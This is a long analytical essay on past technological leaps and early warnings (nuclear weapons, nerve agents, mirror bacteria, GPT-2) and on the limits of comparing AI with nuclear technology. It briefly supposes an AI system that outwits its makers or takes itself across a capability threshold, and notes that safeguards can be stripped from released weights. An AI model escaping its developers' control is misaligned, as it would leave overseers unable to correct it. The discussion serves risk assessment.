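Fission led to a weapon and recombinant DNA did not, so these two cases cannot show which outcome is more common. That would take a larger set of cases, selected by a rule that ignores their outcomes. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the prospects of AI, tried to build one in *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). It looked for past efforts to address new dangers that worried few leading scientists and that people began to act on at least fifteen years ahead. These criteria are sound because none depends on the outcome. But the resulting list amounts to a single case, because all four entries concern nuclear weapons: Szilard's secret patent, his later campaign for secrecy, the letter he drafted for Einstein, and Wells's novel about atomic war.

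The same group had more success with a narrower question, which is how often a technology leaps far ahead of its own past.

### Measuring a leap in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress it equals. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new device reaches 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the device arrived 95 years early. The group calls a jump of more than 10 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the researchers judge that no plausible continuation of the earlier trend would have reached it.

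If a technology improves by a steady percentage, the researchers count doublings instead of units. Their measure for explosives is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, this rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500. The group's data run from gunpowder in about 800 to the best chemical explosive of 1942. Two doublings in 1,142 years is one every 571 years. The step to nuclear weapons was

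log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 11.1 doublings,

and 11.1 × 571 comes to about 6,300 years. With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, gives a homelier version. An amount of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could have blown up a little over three in the 1930s, and about nine thousand a decade later.

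The result is quite different for explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600 for the same energy. An early plutonium bomb cost some $335 million to make and yielded about 20,000 tons, which is

$335 million / 20,000 ≈ $16,800 per ton.

If the cost of each of the nine bombs built by 1946 also includes a share of the Manhattan Project's cost, the figure is $111,000. On these numbers, the first nuclear weapons were not good value. AI Impacts acknowledges that the evidence is weak. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate exclude the rest of the bomb, and the cost of an atomic bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks a pilot, just before take-off, whether he knows what his cargo is worth. The group also lacked a long series of earlier prices, so it could not measure a discontinuity.

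AI Impacts attributes the jump in power per kilogram to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not directly to the chain reaction. That explains the size of the jump, but only the chain reaction made the energy usable, and because a bomb needs a critical mass, nobody could start with a tiny one and work upwards. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it saw that it could. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth an enormous investment, so there was no long period of small budgets and slow progress.

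### How common such leaps are

The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. They found at least one large jump in 15 of the trends, and at least one that was both large and robust in 12, or 32%. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
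- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War
- the first intercontinental missile
- nuclear weapons
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, so they describe their figure as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, used a less selective sample in *A prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that had not been compiled with jumps in mind, and judged that 12 of them had a big jump. He guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of these jumps as large and robust, or 4 of the 50 (8%). His judgements were quick and personal, but for technologies in general, his 8% is probably closer to the truth than the researchers' figure.

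A leap on one of these measures is a poor guide to danger. Three of the ten events were weapons, and one of those, the Paris Gun, was a poor weapon. It fired a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous record the group knew of was about one mile, but the shell was small and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Breech-loading rifles changed how armies fought, yet the group found no jump in the firing rate of guns when these rifles appeared.

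### Choosing the measure after the event

The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any ship before it. If ships had been growing by a steady percentage, that jump equaled about 400 years of progress. But warships of the period had been growing faster and faster, and a curve that allows for this reduces the jump to between 11 and 13 years. The estimate for explosives depends just as much on the choice of trend line. Fitting a straight line to the same rough figures, instead of a curve of steady doubling, raises it from 6,300 years to more than three million.

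*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, by Richard Korzekwa of AI Impacts, describes some regularities he noticed in this history. One reader objected to the whole approach, arguing that anyone can find a smooth curve or a sudden leap by choosing the technology, the measure and the dates. "Zoom in far enough and any curve looks smooth," the reader wrote. On this view, someone in the 1930s who wanted to predict the atomic bomb should have ignored the history of explosives and studied the measured masses of atoms, which showed how much energy uranium could release.

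The reader is right that nobody could have predicted the bomb from the trend in explosives. Atomic masses were better evidence, although the physicists who knew them still disagreed about whether anyone would ever release the energy. The objection is also much weaker once someone specifies the harm they are worried about. Power per kilogram and power per dollar are both legitimate measures, and they give different answers because they address different questions. An aeroplane can lift only so much, so power per kilogram is the right measure for whether one aircraft could destroy a city. Power per dollar is better for whether a government could afford to destroy many cities.

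Atlantic crossing speeds show how steady improvement can produce a sudden jump. The first aeroplane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the record-holding liners of 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean then, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the 1,600 miles until 1919. By then they had been getting faster for 16 years, and the first one across averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone watching the speed and range of rockets could have foreseen the missile's leap in the same way. Many dangerous thresholds may be like this, where a record stays the same while the technology that will break it improves elsewhere.

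### Two weapons that worked

Governments worried about bombing from the air before there were aeroplanes. At the Hague in July 1899 they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or from similar new devices, for five years. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December 1903. In 1908 H. G. Wells published *The War in the Air*, in which German airships bomb New York. On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped four small bombs on Ottoman positions near Tripoli. Measured from the Wright brothers' flight, the recognition lag was minus four years and the application lag just under eight years.

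Gavotti's bombs did almost no damage, which fits Korzekwa's finding that the first version of a device is nearly always too bad to have much practical use. He names the atomic bomb as the clearest exception, and thinks its builders had to solve the practical problems in advance because they were working quickly, in secret and with extremely scarce materials. People who warned of aerial bombing were right about the kind of harm, but governments badly misjudged its scale, even though they had years of weak bombing to learn from before bombers could wreck a city. In 1937 British planners expected an air attack to kill some 600,000 people in its first 60 days. German bombs and missiles killed about a tenth as many British civilians in the whole of the Second World War.

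Nerve agents were a real danger but caused no public alarm. In December 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for insecticides when he made the compound later called tabun. Within weeks he and an assistant fell ill from a trace of it. German companies had to report discoveries of military value, so the army soon took over the work and kept the discovery secret. A factory began production in 1942 and made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun.

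Germany never used tabun in battle. Historians usually attribute this to fear of retaliation against German cities, a fear that rested partly on a mistake. In 1943 the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler that the Allies probably had such agents too. The Allies had none, and learned about tabun only when they captured German shells in April 1945, more than eight years after its discovery.

The application lag for nerve agents depends on which event marks the end of the lag. For fission, it was the first test of a working weapon. By that standard, tabun took between five and six years. Measured to its first use in war, tabun took 47 years, since Iraq first used it against Iranian troops in 1984. The threshold of access came later still, in 1994 and 1995, when the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed about twenty people with sarin, a related agent.

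### A bomb that failed its test, and a machine nobody has built

A nuclear isomer is a nucleus stuck in a high-energy state. One isomer of hafnium, a metal, stores about 2.4 MeV per nucleus and releases it so slowly that half remains after 31 years. A gram of it contains as much energy as about 300 kilograms of TNT, or about a sixtieth of the energy a gram of uranium-235 releases when it fissions. In January 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that X-rays from a dental machine had made the isomer release its energy slightly faster. If that was correct, someone might one day be able to build a handheld bomb that releases all the energy at once.

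In 2001, physicists from three American national laboratories repeated the test with a far more powerful X-ray source and saw no effect. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, kept funding work on the idea for several years, until Congress stopped the money. Even a confirmed effect would not have been enough, because nobody showed that the radiation from one nucleus could set off another. As far as anyone knows, the isomer, like radium, has a multiplication factor of zero.

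K. Eric Drexler's warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986) had the opposite fault, with a multiplication factor but no device. Drexler, an American engineer, foresaw molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines the size of large molecules that would build things atom by atom. Some of them might build copies of themselves. A machine that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would go through 36 doublings in ten hours, and

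2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler calculated that copies of a self-replicating machine would outweigh the earth within two days if they did not run out of material first. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. His arithmetic is correct, but no such machine exists.

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used Drexler's scenario to argue that people should give up some lines of research. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected to Drexler's programme, arguing that mechanical fingers could not place atoms one by one because the fingers would be too fat and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that his designs needed no such fingers, and pointed to the ribosome, the structure in every living cell that assembles proteins, as proof that molecular machines can build things. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that factories would not need free-roaming replicators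 and that an accident of this kind was unlikely. Forty years after the book appeared, nobody has built such a machine or proved that it cannot be built. Drexler's later view is a good reason to worry less about accidents, but it does not address the risk that someone builds a replicator on purpose.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life on earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, and the viruses and other organisms that prey on bacteria, identify their targets largely by shape, so they might not recognise it. If nothing killed it, a mirror bacterium could in principle spread through people, animals, crops and soil.

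Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, dates the first warning to 1992. After a team made the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University briefly remarked that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life. Hardly anyone pursued this for almost three decades. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest projects to the US National Science Foundation, and chose mirror bacteria as one worth funding. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who attended. The group included no specialist in immunology or infectious disease.

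Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the risk with money from the charity Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described it to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he had made a mistake. Relman found no mistake and asked ecologists and immunologists, who could not reassure him either. In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. Several of them had attended the 2019 meeting, and one, Kate Adamala, had shared a grant to work towards mirror cells.

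The recognition lag was therefore less than a year if it ends with the Purdue remark, or 32 years if it ends with the first thorough assessment. Either end date is defensible. The 1992 remark was correct, but nobody could come close to making the organism it described, and Szilard's patent was much the same in this respect. The later delay occurred because chemists did not know how far biologists had got towards building cells from scratch, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

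In 2026 official bodies mostly agree with the warning. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that no mirror organism exists and that making one is probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, gives the same estimate but warns that progress on the parts could lower the cost and let a wider range of people try. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect such organisms.

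Scientists still dispute the danger of mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage". Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports modelling in which natural cells outcompete them in the wild. In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, the biochemist David Perrin says that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells.

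These objections weaken the most extreme forecast, in which nothing holds the bacteria back. They do less to counter the narrower fear that a microbe which competes badly in soil could still be dangerous inside a patient whose defences respond late. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at Pittsburgh, was at first unworried because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the earlier step, in which immune cells have to detect an invader, because the receptors they use are handed. Settling the question by experimenting on mirror bacteria would require making some first.

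Biologists cannot yet make a mirror cell because they have no mirror ribosome and cannot assemble any living cell, mirror or ordinary, from scratch. Adamala and others want research to stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks a mirror ribosome would help to make medicines and would still be a long way from a living organism. BBC Science Focus cites estimates that a mirror cell is 10 to 30 years away. If anyone ever makes one, that would be an application lag of 44 to 64 years, counted from 1992.

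### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in passable English. It published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the complete model on 5 November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then there was much less reason to withhold it, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own copy in August, made with about $50,000 worth of computing.

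Many researchers had accused OpenAI of exaggerating, and they were right about GPT-2 itself. Its text tended to wander after a few paragraphs, and a spammer could already hire people who wrote better. But OpenAI had also said that it wanted time to consider what later systems would do, and within a few years people were using much better models for the kinds of abuse it had listed. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but early and roughly correct about where the technology was heading, so listing it under a single verdict would be misleading.

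### The six cases together

In the table, a dash means that there has been no destructive use to measure.

| Technology | Discovery | First warning | First destructive use | Recognition lag | Application lag | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight and aerial bombing | December 1903 | July 1899 | November 1911 | Minus 4 years | Just under 8 years | At first, range, load and accuracy |
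| Nerve agents | December 1936 | January 1937, in secret | Weapons from 1942; in battle, 1984 | Weeks | 5 to 6 years to a weapon, 47 to battle | In the Second World War, only a decision to use them |
| Hafnium isomer weapon | Claimed in January 1999, never confirmed | With the claim | None | None | – | The effect itself, and a chain reaction |
| Molecular nanotechnology | None | 1986 | None | The warning came first | – (40 years since the warning) | A machine that can copy itself |
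| Mirror-image bacteria | First mirror protein in 1992; no organism | 1992; in depth, December 2024 | None | Under a year, or 32 years | – (34 years so far) | A mirror ribosome and a cell built from scratch |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The same day | None known on a large scale | None | – | Text good enough to be worth misusing |

The table can't show how often public alarms come true, because its cases were chosen to differ in useful ways, not at random. It has five public alarms, since nerve agents drew no public warning before the end of the war. The alarm about bombing came true, and the one about hafnium was wrong. The other three are open or mixed, so the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from one in five to four in five. Even if those three were settled and all five had been chosen at random, the sample would be too small for a precise estimate. If exactly one of the five had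 come true, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 72%.

The application lags seem more consistent. Bombing took just under eight years and nerve agents between five and six, close to the six and a half years for fission. The Changing Lanes newsletter article *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) adds two shorter lags, four years for mustard gas (from a laboratory accident in 1913 to its use in 1917) and three for dynamite (from Alfred Nobel's patent in 1867 to the Franco-Prussian War). But chemists had made mustard gas several times in the nineteenth century without attracting notice, so its lag is four years only if counted from the accident. The author also chose both substances because they did harm.

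All these short lags come from weapons that somebody built. Cases where no application has appeared after 34 or 40 years have no lag to measure yet, so any average leaves them out. The lags therefore suggest only that when a destructive use was possible with the means of the time, and someone wanted it, it took roughly three to eight years. Someone facing a new discovery can't tell from this whether a destructive use is possible.

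State funding shortened the time from discovery to weapon for tabun, as it did for fission, and war did the same for bombing. By 1918 British aircraft were dropping 750-kilogram bombs, only seven years after Gavotti threw his by hand. Funding did not produce a hafnium weapon, because there was apparently no effect to develop. If anything, official interest made the idea look stronger than the measurements did.

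Secrecy affects the two lags differently. It hardly slowed the German army, which knew about tabun within months. But it hid the threat from the people who would have had to defend against it, so their recognition lag was eight years instead of a few weeks. OpenAI's restraint achieved less because the company had described its method, and outsiders needed only six months to copy the result. A search for past alarms will also miss cases that governments still keep secret, and those are more likely than most to be real weapons.

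### When a warning works

If people heed a warning and the harm never comes, the outcome looks the same as if the warning had been a false alarm, as happened under Asilomar's strict rules. According to Think Global Health, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, as far as its contributors know. If there are still no mirror bacteria in 2060, people will disagree about whether the scientists who warned of them in 2024 prevented a catastrophe or were wrong about the danger.

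A little arithmetic shows how much a quiet outcome can reveal. Suppose that a real danger would certainly have done harm by now unless people acted on the warning, and let h be the chance that their action prevented it. If the danger was real, the chance of seeing no harm is h. If it was imaginary, the chance is 1. The absence of harm therefore favours "imaginary" by a factor of

1 / h.

If the precautions were weak and h was 0.2, the factor is 5, which is decent evidence of a false alarm. If h was 0.9, the factor is only 1.1. If everybody stopped the dangerous work completely, h is 1 and the quiet years are no evidence either way.

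Better evidence about whether a danger was real comes from people who tested the mechanism or ignored the advice. Physicists tested the hafnium claim, so it counts as a false alarm rather than a danger averted. Before 1 January 2000, many governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers misreading the new year's date. Countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. However, those countries also benefited from software that others had repaired.

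Nerve agents show why the record of use alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a technology is. In 1945 Germany had thousands of tonnes of tabun and the Allies had no idea what it was, but a historian who counted only battlefield deaths would have listed it among the dangers that came to nothing.

Alarms look less reliable than they are when people count prevented dangers as false alarms, and more reliable than they are when people forget the alarms that really were false. Nobody knows which error is larger.

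Neither kind of better evidence is fully available for mirror bacteria, because the decisive experiment would itself be dangerous and nobody is known to be ignoring the advice. Scientists can still test parts of the argument. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is among the organisations offering grants for research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would work on mirror cells. Strong immune responses to a wide range of mirror molecules would support Perrin, and weak ones would support Hand, years before anybody could build the organism.

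## Where the comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds and where it fails

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 analogies for AI. Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one and is misleading American policy. Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than electrification, because its risks are systemic and the institutions that have to deal with them are inadequate. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison as a basis for policy because AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses throughout the economy. LaRoche and Panda's *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (October 2026) discusses what eighty years of nuclear governance can teach about AI.

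Most of this dispute is about how governments should control AI. Whether the comparison helps people recognise a dangerous threshold is a narrower question and may have a different answer. Someone who thinks an atomic energy agency for AI is a hopeless idea could still learn from the physicists of 1939 how people overlook a threshold.

### Forty-three works on nuclear lessons

Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or regulation to advise on AI, and selected 43. She groups them into four problem areas: the early years of a new technology, security and rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within one country. Only the first group mainly covers the years when fission crossed its thresholds.

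The scholars she reviews usually justify the comparison by saying that both technologies could transform society, have peaceful and harmful uses, began with scientific breakthroughs and matter to national power. They often base the comparison on how much harm the technologies could do. The differences they cite most often are that AI is software, that it is advancing unusually fast, that private companies lead it, that outsiders find it hard to monitor, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks.

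Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are only slightly alike. Nuclear strategy offers concepts such as deterrence, and the bold proposals of the 1940s make bold proposals for AI easier to discuss. Nuclear history can also show what will not work, sometimes because the two technologies differ. For example, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they have very powerful systems, since their rivals would soon learn the key ideas and leave them little time. Even if AI has nothing comparable to the neutron, his lesson holds as long as AI companies keep secrets no better than Los Alamos did.

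Her sample can't be used to estimate how many scholars think the comparison is sound. She left out works that discuss the comparison but don't examine a nuclear case in enough depth, and works that make no recommendation. These criteria make sense for collecting lessons, but anyone who dismissed the comparison in a few pages would not be among the 43.

Hatz also notes that the earlier studies often looked to the 1940s, while more recent ones tend to look to the treaties and regulators that came later. This choice matters for judging thresholds because it takes for granted the stage AI has reached, which is what an assessor is trying to find out. Comparing AI today to fission in 1939 assumes that the destructive use lies ahead and may not work, while comparing it to fission in 1957, when states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, assumes that the destructive use already exists.

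### What the likenesses are worth

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear technology, and consider the differences more important. Many of the similarities that they and others cite are real, but few help us recognise a dangerous threshold.

| Likeness | Use in judging a threshold |
|---|---|
| Both could cause a catastrophe | None, because this assumes the answer |
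| Both have peaceful and harmful uses | Very little, because the same is true of aeroplanes and fertiliser |
| Both began with scientific breakthroughs | Little, because most breakthroughs lead to no weapon |
| Rival great powers want both | Some, because rivalry affects how soon somebody builds a thing that can work |
| Leading scientists gave warnings about both | Some, depending on their evidence |
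| Both depend on scarce physical inputs | A good deal, for the threshold of capability |

Tallarita makes the best case for using the comparison to understand developers' motives. He read Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to find out why scientists kept working on something they knew was so dangerous, and found their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers today. He concludes that if superintelligence (AI that surpasses people at every kind of thinking) can be built, somebody will almost certainly build it. This is plausible, but it doesn't help us judge whether AI has crossed the threshold of possibility, because it applies only if superintelligence can be built.

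Uranium differed from lithium because it could sustain a chain reaction, and none of these similarities shows that AI has an equivalent. The obvious candidate is recursive self-improvement. Without some such mechanism, the table shows only that both technologies are important and frighten people, which is not evidence that they are dangerous in the same way.

### A constant of nature and a test result

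In March 1939 physicists learned in an afternoon that fission releases neutrons, without first building a reactor. The number of neutrons released is a property of the nucleus, so a result from New York also held in Hamburg.

AI developers have no figure comparable to the amount of nuclear material that should worry inspectors. In a paper for a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon. Inspectors can therefore say in advance how much of either would be a concern. Some people treat computing power as AI's equivalent of uranium, but Panda thinks a dangerous quantity of it is much harder to define, because a model's data, design and training methods also matter.

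Developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Participants at the roundtable called AI models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others. They added that the science of evaluating the most advanced models is still young. A high score on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another, and a failure can be hard to interpret.

Suppose that evaluators let a model attempt a harmful task 50 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is

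1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

If the true rate were that high, a user who made 40 attempts would have a 91% chance of at least one success, since

1 − (1 − 0.058)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91.

So 50 failures in a row would not show that the model is safe when used by someone patient who can recognise a success. The result also applies only to that model, with the tools and instructions the evaluators gave it.

Assessors of AI therefore have no single decisive number like the count of neutrons released by fission. But they can often test a finished model by giving it a harmless imitation of the dangerous task, whereas in 1940 no small experiment could show physicists whether a bomb was practicable. It should therefore be easier to settle whether a given model has an ability than it was to settle whether anyone could make enough uranium-235. Predicting what the next model will be able to do is harder than testing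 a finished one.

### Many uses and a disputed line

Klyman and Piliero's best argument concerns the line between peaceful and military use. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel, and Klyman and Piliero write that neither process has a peaceful purpose. Inspectors can therefore treat either one as a warning sign. AI has no equivalent step. The same model might help a chemist discover a medicine and a terrorist make a nerve agent, so a model's skill at chemistry doesn't by itself indicate bad intentions.

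In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, objects that the nuclear line was never so clear. She points out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay. States settled these disputes through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and the rules they agreed on were not necessarily the most foolproof.

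Röhrlich is right about the history, and the critics overstate their case. France, for example, extracts plutonium from used fuel to make more fuel for its power stations. But the diplomats were negotiating about rules and purposes. They could move the policy threshold but not the capability threshold, because the critical mass of uranium-235 was the same whatever they agreed. People who set policy thresholds for AI also argue about rules, but they have no agreed physical quantity to refer to. Röhrlich's point therefore narrows the difference between the two technologies but does not remove it. It is also a reason not to treat a company's or a government's official limit as the place where danger begins, since the limit may only reflect what the parties were willing to accept.

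Participants at the roundtable found that debate became unproductive when people treated AI as a single thing despite its many uses, or shifted from discussing tools that support decisions to discussing agents that act on their own. They recommended specifying the system, its job and the control people keep over it. The physicists of 1939 had much less need to define their subject, because everyone who worried about a uranium explosion was worrying about the same thing.

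A bomb also has no aims of its own. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay on AI and deterrence, observes that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, whereas AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. A government took fission across the threshold of capability, but an AI system could conceivably take itself across, and nothing in nuclear history would help an assessor recognise that case.

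### Scarce chips and files that anyone can copy

Klyman and Piliero acknowledge one useful similarity. An advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialised chips, just as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. When they wrote, the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. An assessor can therefore narrow down who could train the most capable models by finding out who has the chips. Officials in 1939 had a similar concern about who could buy Belgium's uranium.

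Hidden AI chips are harder to detect than hidden nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Some scholars in Hatz's review doubt that anyone could monitor AI as closely as inspectors monitor nuclear material. Mauricio Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear arms control, thinks monitoring AI could be manageable if inspectors focus on the hardware and start preparing early.

The comparison fails once training is finished, because the product is a file of numbers, the model's weights. Nuclear inspectors rely on keeping accounts of material such as uranium-235, which show a shortage if some is stolen, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place. Klyman and Piliero write that if a developer publishes the weights, very little can be done to stop the model from spreading, and further training can cheaply remove its safeguards. In 2024, many models just one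 generation behind the best were free to download.

The long gap between capability and access for fission is a poor guide to AI, because AI models can be copied, unlike uranium. This difference matters most for abilities that need only software, such as finding flaws in other software. Harms that also require laboratory skill or scarce materials would spread more slowly, because copying a file does not provide those.

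Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the president of the United States, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. Each company head can decide to release a model that others may later use to harm millions of people. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful insofar as it draws attention to this concentration of power in individuals. An assessor therefore has to watch companies' release decisions as well as their scientific results.

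### Public proof and gradual harm

The destruction of Hiroshima and the American announcement showed the whole world that atomic bombs worked. Advanced AI is unlikely to offer such clear evidence, according to the Modern War Institute essay, which calls this problem "threshold observability". In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in secret, and American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of it on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials did not believe that their country's monopoly was over. Panda writes that President Harry Truman appears to have remained sceptical well after 1949.

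The first superintelligent system will not leave traces that an air filter can catch, as a nuclear test can. According to the essay, people will probably accept its existence slowly, particularly if its intelligence does not look human. Panda suggests that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", and that its effects may spread over years, as those of electricity and aviation did.

For harms of this kind, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* instead compares AI to nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause harvests to fail around the world. AI could similarly disrupt societies through uncertain chains of effects, as false information breeds distrust and weakens democratic life. Scientists did not work out the theory of nuclear winter until the early 1980s, nearly four decades after Hiroshima, so even a very public demonstration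 of the bomb had not revealed one of its worst dangers. The comparison is a useful corrective, but it offers little help in judging whether AI has crossed a dangerous threshold. Distrust has many causes besides AI and no clear threshold comparable to critical mass. Unless people agree beforehand what they will measure, they can argue indefinitely about whether such a harm has arrived.

The lack of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima weakens comparisons with 1945 much more than comparisons with 1939 and 1940, though critics treat it as a reason to distrust them all. Comparisons with 1945 can mislead because someone who waits for an explosion may miss a harm that builds up slowly. But in 1939 and 1940 physicists had not seen a nuclear explosion either, and people who waited for public proof of the danger did not get it until a bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

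Public proof of the bomb did not settle what to do about it, either. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time thought that nobody could stop it, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. She thinks the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the authority's founders as the future of AI looks to policymakers now. If so, the lack of agreement about AI differs less from nuclear history than many of the scholars in Hatz's review suppose.

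### Companies in place of a government

The AI race is a poor match for the Manhattan Project, although the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. Participants at the roundtable complained that Washington's frequent references to the Manhattan Project obscure the fact that the government is not the main builder. The name also suggests a known device that will either work or fail on a particular day, but AI developers have not agreed on what would count as finishing.

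The difference in funding matters most when an assessor estimates how long a discovery will take to be applied. American work on fission had little money until 1941. The roundtable's report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion, evidently in today's prices, and investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion, at least eight times as much. Most of that investment is for commercial uses, so it does not measure anyone's effort to do harm, but it means that progress in AI need not wait for a government to decide to fund it. The lag between the discovery of fission and its application is therefore a poor basis for predicting the lag for AI. If lack of money was the main cause of delay in 1939 and 1940, a prediction based on fission would probably be too long.

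Private ownership can both help and hinder outside scrutiny of AI. The public knew nothing of Los Alamos until a bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, whereas anyone can buy access to a commercial AI model and test it. But a company can also keep a model or a worrying test result secret.

The knowledge needed to recognise a danger may also be spread across different groups. Participants at the roundtable repeatedly said that policymakers understand AI models too poorly to write precise rules, while developers know too little about nuclear operations to predict how their models might behave in a crisis. At Los Alamos, physicists and weapon designers worked side by side. In this respect AI is closer to mirror-image bacteria, where chemists and biologists each had only part of the relevant knowledge.

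### Whether to compare at all

A broader objection, which applies to nearly every analogy for the risks of AI, is that people tend to choose analogies for the mood they create. A speaker can alarm an audience by likening AI to a chimpanzee raised from infancy that may one day attack its owner, or reassure them by likening it to a golden retriever. Neither comparison is evidence about how an AI system behaves, but both leave listeners feeling that they understand AI. According to this objection, an analogy can explain an idea or show that something is conceivable, but anyone who wants to show that it is likely should gather all the relevant cases, including the comforting ones, or argue directly from what is known about AI.

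Defenders of the comparison argue that nobody can think about something new without comparing it to something familiar. Critics who make their own forecasts tend to rely on comparisons they don't state. A writer who predicts that AI systems will emerge within human society and learn its values is implicitly comparing them to children, and readers may find that harder to challenge than an open comparison. Extrapolating from current trends also requires choosing which past cases to trust.

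The objection seems right that the comparison can't justify conclusions, but too strict about using it to raise questions. One way to apply the objection is to remove the nuclear comparison from a claim and check whether the claim still stands. "People can copy model weights, so access could follow soon after release" still stands, but "AI will have its Hiroshima" doesn't, because the comparison is its only support. The roundtable's verdict that the comparison is "informative and incomplete" is vague by itself, but this test separates most of what is informative from the rest.

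### What an assessor can learn from it

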